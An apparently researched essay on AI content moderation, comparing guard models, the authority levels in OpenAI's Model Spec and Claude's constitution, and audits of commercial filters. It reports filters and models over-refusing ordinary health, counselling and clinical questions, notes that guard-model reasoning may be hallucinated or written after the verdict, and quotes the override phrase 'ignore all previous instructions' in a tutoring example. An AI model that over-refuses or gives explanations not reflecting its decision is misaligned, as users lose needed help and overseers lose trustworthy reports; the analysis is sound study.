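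Supporters can also argue that people can read and dispute a written rule. A conventional classifier's boundary exists only as numbers inside the model, and even the vendor has to test examples to find it. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that their training method may not suit highly subjective categories, but see some value in the restriction because it "forces explicit articulation of moderation criteria". Writing the peer-support policy, for example, required a decision about smaller doses, an issue that a developer using a ready-made drug category might never notice.

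But people can dispute only the rules they can see. The developer's staff can read the policy, and so can outside advisers if the developer shares it. A user whose message disappears may still not know why unless the developer publishes the rule. The text also doesn't contain the whole rule, because the vendor's training still affects how the model interprets words like "encourage" and "lenient".

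### A reasoning trace or a score

When a filter makes a mistake, the developer needs to find out why, and filters differ in how much explanation they give. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), for example, describes a compact model that accepts a free-form policy and can either give a quick verdict or write a short line of reasoning first.

| Model | What the developer writes | What the model returns |
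|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A policy | Reasoning and a verdict |
| Shieldstral | An instruction and a yes/no question | A score from 0 to 1 |
| DynaGuard | A list of rules | A verdict, with optional reasoning or explanation |
| Nemotron 3.5 | A free-form policy | A verdict, with optional reasoning and violated categories |

Suppose gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flags the question about a second pill. The developer can read the reasoning and may find that the model treated the question as personal dosing advice. The obvious fix is to say in the policy that the rule against such advice applies only to the chatbot. If Shieldstral gives the same question a score of 0.62, the developer learns that the decision was close but not what caused it. Asking narrower questions might locate the problem, with some guesswork.

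A score lets the developer sort messages, send the close cases to a person and measure what happens at different thresholds. With only a verdict of 0 or 1, the main way to make the filter more cautious is to rewrite the policy, and it is hard to predict how many more messages a new sentence will catch.

Developers should also be careful about what they infer from a reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied. A trace could therefore cite a rule that the developer never wrote. Even a sensible trace does not prove that the stated reason produced the verdict. In its fast mode, for example, DynaGuard writes any explanation after the verdict, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce it.

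Nemotron 3.5 has a quick mode meant for filtering where speed matters and a reasoning mode meant for reviews and audits. The peer-support app could save time by filtering messages in the quick mode and running the model again with reasoning when a user complains. But that reasoning would belong to the second decision, so it may not explain the first, and the two verdicts may even differ.

OpenAI also says in the gpt-oss-safeguard model card that the model's raw reasoning is meant for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. Someone who wants to know why the app blocked a question therefore still needs an explanation from the developer.

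### Developers who write lax rules

A developer who can write any policy can write a very permissive one. The company behind a companion chatbot might define self-harm as an explicit statement that the user intends to die today, because every intervention interrupts a paying customer. An adaptable guard model that works properly would apply that definition and let through most worrying messages. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that whether a policy gives wise answers is "immaterial" to their training process, and they deliberately included highly permissive policies. To resist a lax policy, a guard model would need its own standard of what is too lax. The vendor would have to supply it, so the developer would no longer be the only one writing the rules.

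Supporters can reply that fixed categories do not stop such a company either, since it could ignore the scores or set a very high threshold. A written policy at least leaves evidence. The company would have more trouble defending a sentence that excludes all but the most explicit statements than a threshold of 0.95, which might have an innocent technical explanation. That evidence helps only if a regulator, a court or a journalist can obtain the policy.

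Many policies are probably lax because developers don't know how to write better ones, and ready-made text can help with those. OpenAI's policies for teenagers cover six subjects, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advised on them, said they help to set "a meaningful safety floor". The phrase is too strong, because a developer can delete any clause. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they do not reflect all of its internal rules. They will be most useful to a small company that wants to protect teenagers but does not know how.

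OpenAI also attaches a usage policy to gpt-oss-safeguard. But developers can download the model and run it on their own machines, where OpenAI has little chance of seeing which rules they apply.

These replies answer the worry about careless developers better than the worry about developers who gain from lax rules. If a gaming forum writes a weak rule on cheating, or an airline forgets to prohibit refunds, the business itself suffers most of the damage, so it has every reason to improve the rule. If a companion app overlooks signs of self-harm, its developer may lose nothing while users come to harm. That developer may understand the product better than any vendor does, but the knowledge protects users only if the developer has a reason to use it for them.

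## The case for dividing the decision among provider, developer and user

The companion app's users need a rule that its developer can't delete, while the peer-support app needs one that a general vendor would probably never write. Supporters of a layered system want to allow for both. The model provider sets outer limits for every application, the developer adjusts the rules within those limits, and the end user adjusts whatever the developer leaves open.

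The argument for dividing the decision is that no single party knows enough to make it alone. The provider sees misuse across thousands of applications but knows little about any one of them. The developer knows what the product is for, and only the user knows whether they are asking about taking a second pill out of curiosity or in an emergency.

Several companies have written down such a system for their language models. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish "model specs", documents that describe how their models should behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Model specs are the most detailed versions of the layered view in use, but they apply to the model that writes the answers, and a bought filter may follow quite different rules.

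### Levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and an instruction at a higher level overrides a conflicting one below it.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, through the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a message added to the conversation | OpenAI only |
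| Developer | The developer, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; the developer can also replace the defaults |
| User | The end user, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and the developer; the user can also replace the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI | The developer or user, even by implication |

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. But one principle, controlling the side effects of the model's actions, dropped from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

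Root rules mostly prohibit things like helping to cause a catastrophe or direct physical harm. The 2025 version illustrates the levels with examples. In one, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but never full solutions, and a pupil types "ignore all previous instructions" and asks for the answer. The model should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the pupil. In another, a developer tells the model to print any book in full on request. The model should offer a summary instead, because a root rule on creators' rights outranks the developer's instruction.

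Users mostly control style and point of view. They can change tone or length implicitly, but they have to ask explicitly to change other defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it expects the user to like it.

In the peer-support app, the developer could tell the model to discuss drug risks frankly but never to suggest a dose. A user could then get blunter answers by asking for them, but not a dose. If the developer had said nothing about doses, only OpenAI's rules would limit the answer.

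The developer can't remove the root and system rules, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls hard rules and which include extra safeguards for users under 18. Some other protections are guaranteed only in OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. In those products, OpenAI promises that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and will be able to see the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages developers who build on its models to do the same but, subject to its usage policies, doesn't require it.

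OpenAI says that these principles may not make sense in every application and that users can always turn to its own products. It also expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That is reasonable for a recipe app that won't discuss sport, but someone asking about a pill they took an hour ago is less likely to look for another chatbot. Competition also does little to correct lax rules that attract customers.

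The layers are also partly hidden from the people below them. Users may not see the developer's instructions, and developers may not know that OpenAI has added a system message, so when the model refuses a question, the developer may not be able to tell whose rule it applied.

Written levels also leave much to the model's judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. One difficult case is deciding whether general information about a drug has become personal dosing advice, and two models trained on the same document could easily disagree about it.

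### Claude's constitution and Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic has a similar hierarchy for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, says Claude should weigh instructions from Anthropic, "operators" (the developers who build on its models) and users. Some limits hold whatever anyone asks, such as the ban on serious help with biological weapons. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice. Claude should put these ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution.

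Within the usage policy, a developer can widen or narrow what Claude does by default. For example, a fiction-writing app can allow depictions of violence, although Claude may still hold back if the user seems to be a child. A developer can also let users change more of Claude's behaviour, up to the developer's own permissions. If the developer has given no instructions on the point, users can still make some changes themselves, such as asking for harsher feedback on their work.

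The constitution also lists things that Claude should do for users whatever the developer says. Claude should tell users when it can't help with something, so that they can look elsewhere, and should direct them to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. This partly addresses the problem of the companion app. If the developer's lax filter lets a worrying message through, Claude should still respond to the danger if it recognises it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

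The constitution describes how the model should behave, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for customers. Some prohibitions apply to every use, with further requirements for high-risk uses and other rules for consumer chatbots, products for minors and AI agents. Anthropic requires human oversight and disclosure that AI is involved when a consumer-facing product deals with subjects such as law, finance or employment. If the peer-support app counted as high-risk, its volunteers might be able to provide that oversight.

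The usage policy also divides enforcement between Anthropic and developers. In its guidance on child safety, Anthropic makes developers responsible for safeguards in their own products and says it monitors use of its models for violations. Organisations that serve minors must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and Anthropic says it will audit these organisations periodically. If an organisation has many violations and has not adopted the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them, though some children may already have been harmed by then.

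OpenAI also has usage policies, separate from the Model Spec, that set out how people should use its models. Either company can enforce such a policy most easily on a model it hosts itself.

### When the filter and the model follow different rules

A separate filter can undo these permissions. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A filter bought from another company adds another layer with its own definitions.

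Suppose the peer-support app runs on a hosted model, and a bought filter with a fixed drug category checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. The developer has told the model to explain risks but not to suggest doses. A user asks the question about the second pill. The filter gives it a drug score of 0.80, above the threshold of 0.70, so the app shows an error. The model would have answered, but it never receives the question, so neither its instructions nor any duty to give safety information when a life is at risk has any effect.

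The developer notices the problem and raises the threshold for incoming messages to 0.85. The question now reaches the model, which replies that some pills take longer than an hour to work, that taking a second one could make the total dose dangerous, and that anyone with certain symptoms needs an ambulance. This reply contains more detail about drugs than the question did, so the filter scores it at 0.90 and blocks it. The user sees the same error as before.

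An answer gets through only if the input filter, the model and the output filter all allow it. The developer can make the app stricter by changing any one of them but has to loosen all three to make it more permissive. Small errors also add up. If the input filter wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable questions, the model wrongly refuses 3% of those it receives, and the output filter wrongly blocks 4% of the replies, the share of acceptable questions that get an answer is

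0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.885

so more than 11% go unanswered, although no single part is wrong more than 5% of the time.

The same arithmetic is the best argument for having several layers. If, to use invented figures, three checks each miss 20% of violations and their errors are unrelated, only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. Real errors are rarely unrelated, because slang that one model misses will often get past the others too. The benefit is therefore smaller than calculated, but can still be worth having for serious harms.

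The Model Spec settles conflicts between instructions given to one model, but nothing similar settles conflicts between that model and someone else's filter. The strictest rule therefore applies by default, even if the party that wrote it knows least about the application. A developer can reduce the problem by giving an adaptable guard model the same policy as the chatbot and reserving the fixed categories for harms that no application should allow. Recording which component blocked each message also helps. Without that record, the developer in this example might have spent a week adjusting the wrong threshold.

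### Giving users a part in writing the rules

In all these schemes, users can change only what the companies above them leave open. Some supporters of dividing the decision go further and argue that people who live under a rule should help write it, because they bear its consequences and often know things its authors don't. People who use drugs, for instance, are likely to know the current slang for a sale and which warnings their friends ignore.

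The simplest way to divide the decision is a personal filter, which lets each user choose what to hide, but the company still defines the categories. Community labelling also lets users choose who defines them. Since 2024 the social network Bluesky has let outside groups run labelling services. A user subscribes to one and decides whether its labels should hide a post, add a warning or do nothing. Bluesky still enforces some rules for everyone. A harm-reduction group could use such a service to label risky dosing advice, using a definition its members had debated.

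This is harder for a chatbot, because the conversations are private, so outsiders can't label them. The same group could instead maintain a written policy, with test examples, for developers to give to an adaptable guard model. Users would then have some influence over the rule without reading one another's messages.

Companies can also consult the public about the rules for a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, which it collects through forms, published criticism and what it calls democratic inputs.

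### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch, a live video platform, lets users control filter settings but not the categories. Its AutoMod tool checks the chat that runs beside each stream. The streamer, who has roughly the role of the developer here, can switch on separate filters for different kinds of hate and set how strict each should be. Viewers have a simpler set of chat filters. Twitch decides what counts as hateful in all these filters.

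Shukla, Chong and colleagues (*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, 2025) audited AutoMod between December 2024 and January 2025. They created private streams so that no real viewer would see the hateful messages. One bot posted comments from four research datasets, a second recorded what appeared in the chat, and a third recorded what AutoMod held back and why. The team drew on more than 107,000 comments and sent about 300,000 messages. Unless a test required otherwise, they set the filters for disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender to the maximum.

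| Dataset | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real comments) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (synthetic implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real implicit hate) | 6% | 3% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so a streamer could not use its flags to tell them apart. DynaHate is deliberately difficult, but AutoMod's result was not reassuring on SBIC either, where annotators had unanimously judged the hateful examples offensive.

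AutoMod seems to miss hateful messages because it relies heavily on slurs. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. When the team took 110 of the missed messages from SBIC and replaced the neutral names of groups with slurs, AutoMod caught every one. The team also used GPT-4o to write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive words or phrases, in educational or empowering contexts. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of them at a middle setting and 98.5% at the maximum, even though Twitch's guidelines explicitly allow some sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. These sentences were designed to test that exception, so the 16% in the table is a better guide to how often AutoMod flags harmless messages in general.

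The streamer's controls did little to help. Once a filter was on, raising its level improved performance by only about 1.1%. A streamer could allow a word so that viewers could use it about themselves, but this would also let through hateful messages containing it. The viewers' own chat filter was no better, since it behaved identically to AutoMod at its maximum setting. Some messages also disappeared before AutoMod checked them, including 54.8% of the hateful ones about sex, sexuality and gender. Shukla and colleagues suspect an earlier filter that covers the whole platform, which would mean another set of rules applies before the streamer's.

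A defender of the layered view can fairly blame AutoMod's poor results on its classifier. The team also gave Twitch's guidelines to seven open-weight language models, which caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24% in the same comparison. A model that can apply Twitch's guidelines could presumably apply a streamer's as well. The audit is therefore good evidence against offering people switches and levels for a badly defined category, but much weaker evidence against letting them help define it.

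### Defaults, other people and token consultation

Critics also doubt that users want this work. Most people leave most settings alone, and someone in distress is not going to adjust a filter. If so, whoever sets the default decides for nearly everyone. Supporters can reply that this makes it more important to consult users about the default. An app can also ask users to choose when the choice matters. The peer-support app might ask new users whether they would like a volunteer to see messages that suggest an overdose, which most people could answer in a few seconds.

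Another problem is that the person who controls a filter is often not the person it protects. If a viewer hides racist messages, other viewers still see them, and so may the person they are about. A dealer on the peer-support app would switch off the rule against selling drugs if allowed to, and someone else might then take a contaminated pill. The usual answer is to let users decide what they see, while the provider or developer sets fixed rules for what they can do to others.

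That answer works less well for self-harm, where the person who wants the filter off may also be the one in danger. A firm rule could protect them in a crisis, but it could also drive away someone who only wanted to talk without being sent to a hotline. The constitution lets users ask Claude to stop recommending professional help, provided there are no signs of risk. This seems sensible, though it depends on how well the model spots those signs.

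Consultation can also be a formality. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and the public can comment, but OpenAI's staff approve the final text. A general survey might do little for the users of the peer-support app, because drug users are a small and unpopular group, and a majority of the public could well vote for a rule that blocks the question about the second pill.

Publishing the rules lets outsiders see what the company did with their comments. Mowshowitz could compare the two versions of the Model Spec, and objected that OpenAI had removed principles such as "love humanity" while saying it had removed style guidance. Critics can't reverse such a change, but a small developer could give its users more power. The peer-support service, for example, could ask a panel of regular users to review a sample of blocked questions each month, and agree in advance to either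 rewrite any rule the panel rejects or publish a reason for keeping it.

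## How well vendor categories fit the places where they are used

If one list of categories suited most applications, the case for a common standard would be strong. The peer-support app would have unusual needs, and almost every other customer could share a list that a large vendor maintains. Researchers have tested how well the categories fit by sending the same texts to several vendors' services and by running filters on material from counselling, hospitals and pregnancy advice.

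### Three kinds of misfit

A vendor's list of categories may lack a harm that the application needs to catch. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 900 simulated messages from people in a mental health crisis, and two clinicians labelled them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 9.7% of the messages about neglect, which is not among its thirteen categories. A helpline for children would need to catch far more of these messages.

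A category may also cover content that the application exists to provide. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three filters on transcripts of 258 counselling conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material, and about 90% of those flags came under "Specialized Advice", a category for financial, medical and legal advice. Counsellors routinely give suggestions and guidance as part of their job.

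A category may also suit an application but cover too much or too little. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a hospital team had GPT-4 draft summaries from patients' notes, and the default filter blocked some prompts as violent. A hospital might well want a filter for violent threats, but a note about an assault has to describe the injuries.

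A classifier can match its vendor's definition exactly and still be wrong for the application in all three ways. That is different from a plain error, where the classifier misapplies the definition. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested filters on questions about pregnancy, and OpenAI's service flagged "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. No sensible definition of violence covers a baby's kicks, so correcting this error would suit every customer.

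A filter's errors can make it harder to notice that a category doesn't suit the place where it is used. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.2% of the chatbot answers in the pregnancy study, mostly as specialised advice. Balloli and colleagues point out that most of the answers contained medical information, so a filter that applied the category consistently should have flagged most or all of them. Llama Guard would therefore work less well in a pregnancy app if it applied the category more accurately.

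### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues' audit is the largest test of bought moderation services. In the Weizenbaum Institute interview *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), Hartmann said that smaller blogs, newspapers and website owners can easily use such services.

The team sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit. The texts were all in English and came from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate speech. SBIC and the partly machine-written ToxiGen contain more implicit hate speech, which belittles a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs. Vendors name their categories differently, so the team picked the categories that best matched each dataset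 and used the highest score among them.

The first experiment measured error rates. Each cell below shows the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
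| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen may be a misprint. The paper also reports an accuracy of 70.3% for the service on that test, which would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful texts. Either way, most services wrongly flagged many harmless texts in HateXplain and missed much of the implicit hate in the last two columns. Google's service wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless texts in every dataset.

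The team also measured each service's AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Jigsaw reports an AUC of 97% to 99% for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues measured 97.2% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but 82.9%, 73.9% and 70.2% on the other three datasets.

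Perspective had probably learned its own definition of toxicity well. Its main score measures roughly the kind of rudeness that drives people out of a discussion, and a calmly worded claim that one race is worth less than another may not be rude in that sense. Its misses on ToxiGen are therefore probably due in part to a mismatch between the score and its use, since a site that wanted to remove hatred would have been using a measure of rudeness.

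Results also differed by target group. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service scored between 82% and 93% for every group on a version of AUC adjusted for comparing groups. Google's scores ranged from 76% for texts about women to 49% for those about Jewish people and 41% for those about disabled people. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless. Microsoft's service scored 49% on texts about LGBTQIA+ people.

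Such gaps could arise because the texts about one group are harder. The second experiment ruled this out by changing only the name of the group. The team compared scores for about 35,000 pairs of sentences, with one sentence naming a marginalised group and the other its dominant counterpart. Most minority terms raised the score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms and appeared at every service, and the word "gay" alone raised scores by an average of 0.24. This is good evidence of plain error, because no vendor defines hate speech as mentioning gay people. Terms for Latin American people often lowered the score slightly, which may help hateful texts about them pass the filter.

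In the third experiment, the team hid words one at a time to estimate how much each contributed to a wrong decision. Words such as "gay" and "muslim" made OpenAI's service more likely to flag harmless texts, while "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts pass. Two of the researchers then read 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses. Counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech) made up 6% to 9% of each service's wrong flags. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's wrong flags but none of Google's or Perspective's. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses. The two researchers also thought some of the "wrong" flags were right, including 13% of Perspective's, so the error rates depend partly on disputed labels.

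Reclaimed slurs are a harder case than the word "gay", because the operators of a children's game may want to block every slur while those of a forum for gay men may not. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an earlier test, HateCheck, in which two commercial services and two other models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. The same four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They could evidently learn that an offensive word has harmless uses, but had not learned this for words used harmlessly mostly within one community.

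The audit's figures are now old, so they are better evidence of how moderation services tend to fail than of how any one of them performs today. Hartmann and colleagues ran their queries between March and August 2024, and repeated the first two experiments with consistent results. The version names they list indicate that they tested version 2 of Google's service, built on the PaLM 2 language model, the 2017-11-27 version of Amazon's, version 1.0 of Microsoft's, v1alpha1 of Perspective and OpenAI's text-moderation-001. OpenAI released omni-moderation a few weeks after the last queries. Microsoft's current filters, which grade severity, are a different product from the Content Moderator in the audit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) discusses Jigsaw's decision to close Perspective.

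### The same sentence at seven vendors

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on sentences built from a template. Three were Perspective API and the dedicated moderation services from OpenAI (by then omni-moderation) and Mistral. The other four were general language models asked to rate hate speech: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

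Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and continued with one of about 55 hostile phrases. Most ended with a call for hostility or harm. Because every group appeared in the same 7,668 combinations, any difference in scores between two groups must come from their names. Positive and neutral sentences, added for comparison, brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

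On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, while Perspective gave them 0.514. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, a wide spread. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 at Mistral and 0.417 at OpenAI, and those about Christians averaged 0.970 at Mistral and 0.588 at Perspective.

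These averages exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing at two vendors. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's service flags sentences scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. The average score for sentences about "woke people" is therefore just above OpenAI's threshold too. But OpenAI's scores varied far more from sentence to sentence than Mistral's, so its service probably let through many sentences that Mistral's flagged.

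The positive sentences give clearer evidence that the services apply different rules. Mistral's service scored sentences praising members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03 on average. For positive sentences containing racial slurs, especially slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and OpenAI's from 0.018 to 0.142. Mistral's service seems to treat the group's identity as a signal of hate, Claude treats a slur as harmful regardless of context, and OpenAI's service gives more weight to the tone of the sentence.

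Fasching and Lelkes count the flags on praise for the Klan as false positives. But a platform could reasonably want to remove such praise, and there OpenAI's service would be making a mistake by not flagging it. A developer who chooses either vendor is also choosing whether to flag such praise, perhaps without having thought about it. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes calls private technology companies "the de facto arbiters of what speech is permissible" and objects that they have no consistent standard.

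Scores were also higher for groups defined by commonly protected characteristics. Hateful sentences averaged 0.822 when they named a group by sexual orientation and 0.786 by race, but 0.557 by education and 0.500 by interest, as with animal rights activists. Vendors may have intended this, since many definitions of hate speech cover race but not hobbies. A classifier that scores hostility towards activists lower may be working exactly as defined, but it would still be a poor fit for a forum for animal rights campaigners.

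The test is limited because its template sentences lack the slang and allusion of real hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes also deliberately gave the general models no definition to apply, so a developer who supplied one might get more agreement.

Guard models with different category lists flag different kinds of text. Stranisci and colleagues ran three of them on 257,210 web sentences that older toxicity filters had let through. Intellectual property and privacy accounted for 69% of the sentences that Llama Guard flagged, while 75% of MD-Judge's flags concerned toxicity and the way texts represent groups. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard put 23% of its flags under politically sensitive topics, so a news site that used it with every category switched on would also filter political content.

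A platform with detailed rules of its own can't expect a ready-made detector to follow them. In *HateModerate*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) built tests for each of Facebook's 41 hate speech policies and found that leading detectors often failed to follow them. When the team added some of its examples to one detector's training data, the detector followed the policies significantly better and did about as well as before on its original tests. The detector could learn Facebook's rules, but its makers had trained it on different ones.

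### Clinics, classrooms and other languages

Vendors' categories might fit other subjects better than hate speech, which is unusually contested. Results from ordinary health messages give some support for this. In the pregnancy study, OpenAI's service flagged 3.57% of user questions, while Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none. In the crisis study, OpenAI's service flagged only one of 900 routine messages about things like appointments and test results. A developer whose users mostly discuss such matters may never notice that someone else wrote the categories.

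The crisis messages were much harder. Nelson and colleagues noted which types of crisis the service's categories cover, so their results separate crises that no category covers from errors on crises that the categories do cover.

| Type of crisis | Covered by OpenAI's categories? | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violence towards others | Yes | 91.6% |
| Self-harm | Yes | 70.2% |
| Suicide | Yes | 67.5% |
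| Abuse | Partly | 49.3% |
| Substance misuse | Partly | 35.0% |
| Eating disorders | Partly | 27.2% |
| Psychosis | No | 20.8% |
| Neglect | No | 9.7% |

The misses on suicide look like errors, because OpenAI's definition covers the subject. The misses on neglect and psychosis reflect a poor fit between the categories and the use, because OpenAI never offered to catch either. The peer-support app's operators would care most about the 35.0% for substance misuse, since they could easily assume that a safety filter would detect someone in trouble with drugs.

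Verily, a health technology company, paid for the study and makes a competing filter, which caught 99% of the crises in a dataset Verily also created. OpenAI's service did much better on 794 messages from Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 dataset than on Verily's, catching 88.2% of those that clinicians considered a suicide or self-harm crisis. A broader list of categories doesn't guarantee a better result either. Nvidia's guard model, which has 23 risk categories, caught 76% of the crises in Verily's dataset but also flagged 220 of the 900 routine messages.

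Kim and colleagues also tested whether the filters caught replies on the therapist's side of the conversation that were toxic or inappropriate for counselling. OpenAI's service caught 9% of them, ShieldGemma caught 3% and Llama Guard 3 caught 34%. But Llama Guard flagged acceptable replies almost as often as bad ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on bad and acceptable replies, was 50.9%. Since it caught 34.3% of the bad replies, this implies that it passed about 67.5% of the acceptable ones and flagged the other 32.5%.

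A general list of harms has no rule against a dismissive or overbearing therapist, so much of the problem is again a missing category. The team then tried giving each system another vendor's definitions. This had no effect on fixed services such as OpenAI's, and the results were not reliable enough to use. A small model that the team trained on mental health examples did best, but it caught only 51% of the bad replies.

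Filters can also remove the cases that matter most to a clinic. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, Microsoft's filter stopped GPT-4 from processing 3 of 200 emergency department notes, and the researchers left those notes out. If the filter reacted to descriptions of violence or self-harm, the omitted notes were probably not a random sample. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* compared three chatbots on real questions to a sexual health clinic. One, built on Microsoft's Azure, could not answer some questions because of its restricted configuration. With those questions removed, it was almost as accurate as the best of the three, so the restrictions explained much of the difference in accuracy.

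*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found similar problems in education and computer security, where ChatGPT's child accounts blocked harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts that quote slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. OpenAI does not sell these controls as a filter, but a school that bought a filter relying on the same kind of keywords would probably have the same trouble.

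Language affects the fit even when everyone agrees on the rule. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual guard models, on hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but Arabic and Hindi in Latin script stayed close to chance, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which sells safety tools, and would benefit if customers lost confidence in existing filters.

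*SingGuard* (2026), which presents another competing guard model, reports a similar pattern for Llama Guard 3. On two multilingual sets of prompts, about 95% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 58% of the unsafe prompts in one set and 29% in the other. These misses are errors unless the vendor intended to protect speakers of some languages less than others. For a developer in Cairo, they have the same effect as a missing category, because unsafe prompts get through either way.

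### What a new threshold can repair

A developer who finds that a filter fits badly will usually try changing the threshold first, and this sometimes works. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1% of harmless texts but missed 75% of hateful ones. Its AUC was 82.9%, meaning that it ranked most hateful texts above most harmless ones, so the threshold was too high for that material. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts but wrongly flagged some harmless ones. OpenAI's service might also catch more messages about suicide at a lower threshold, since it raised so few false alarms.

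Hartmann and colleagues found that AUC was usually higher than accuracy, which suggests badly placed thresholds caused some of the errors they measured. They criticise vendors other than Jigsaw for giving customers little guidance on where to set thresholds. Google's service, however, had an AUC of 52.2% on HateXplain, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a new threshold would mostly have exchanged wrong flags for misses.

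Changing other settings can fix some mismatches. The hospital team solved its problem with discharge summaries by using a custom moderation configuration. A counselling service could ignore flags for specialised advice, but it would then get no warning if its chatbot told someone to stop taking a medicine.

Developers cannot use settings to add a category that the vendor never made. A low enough threshold for self-harm might happen to catch a few messages about neglect, but the developer would still have no score for neglect. A threshold also cannot separate two messages with identical words. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger grooming a child or from an older brother planning a surprise. A filter that receives only the message has to give both the same score.

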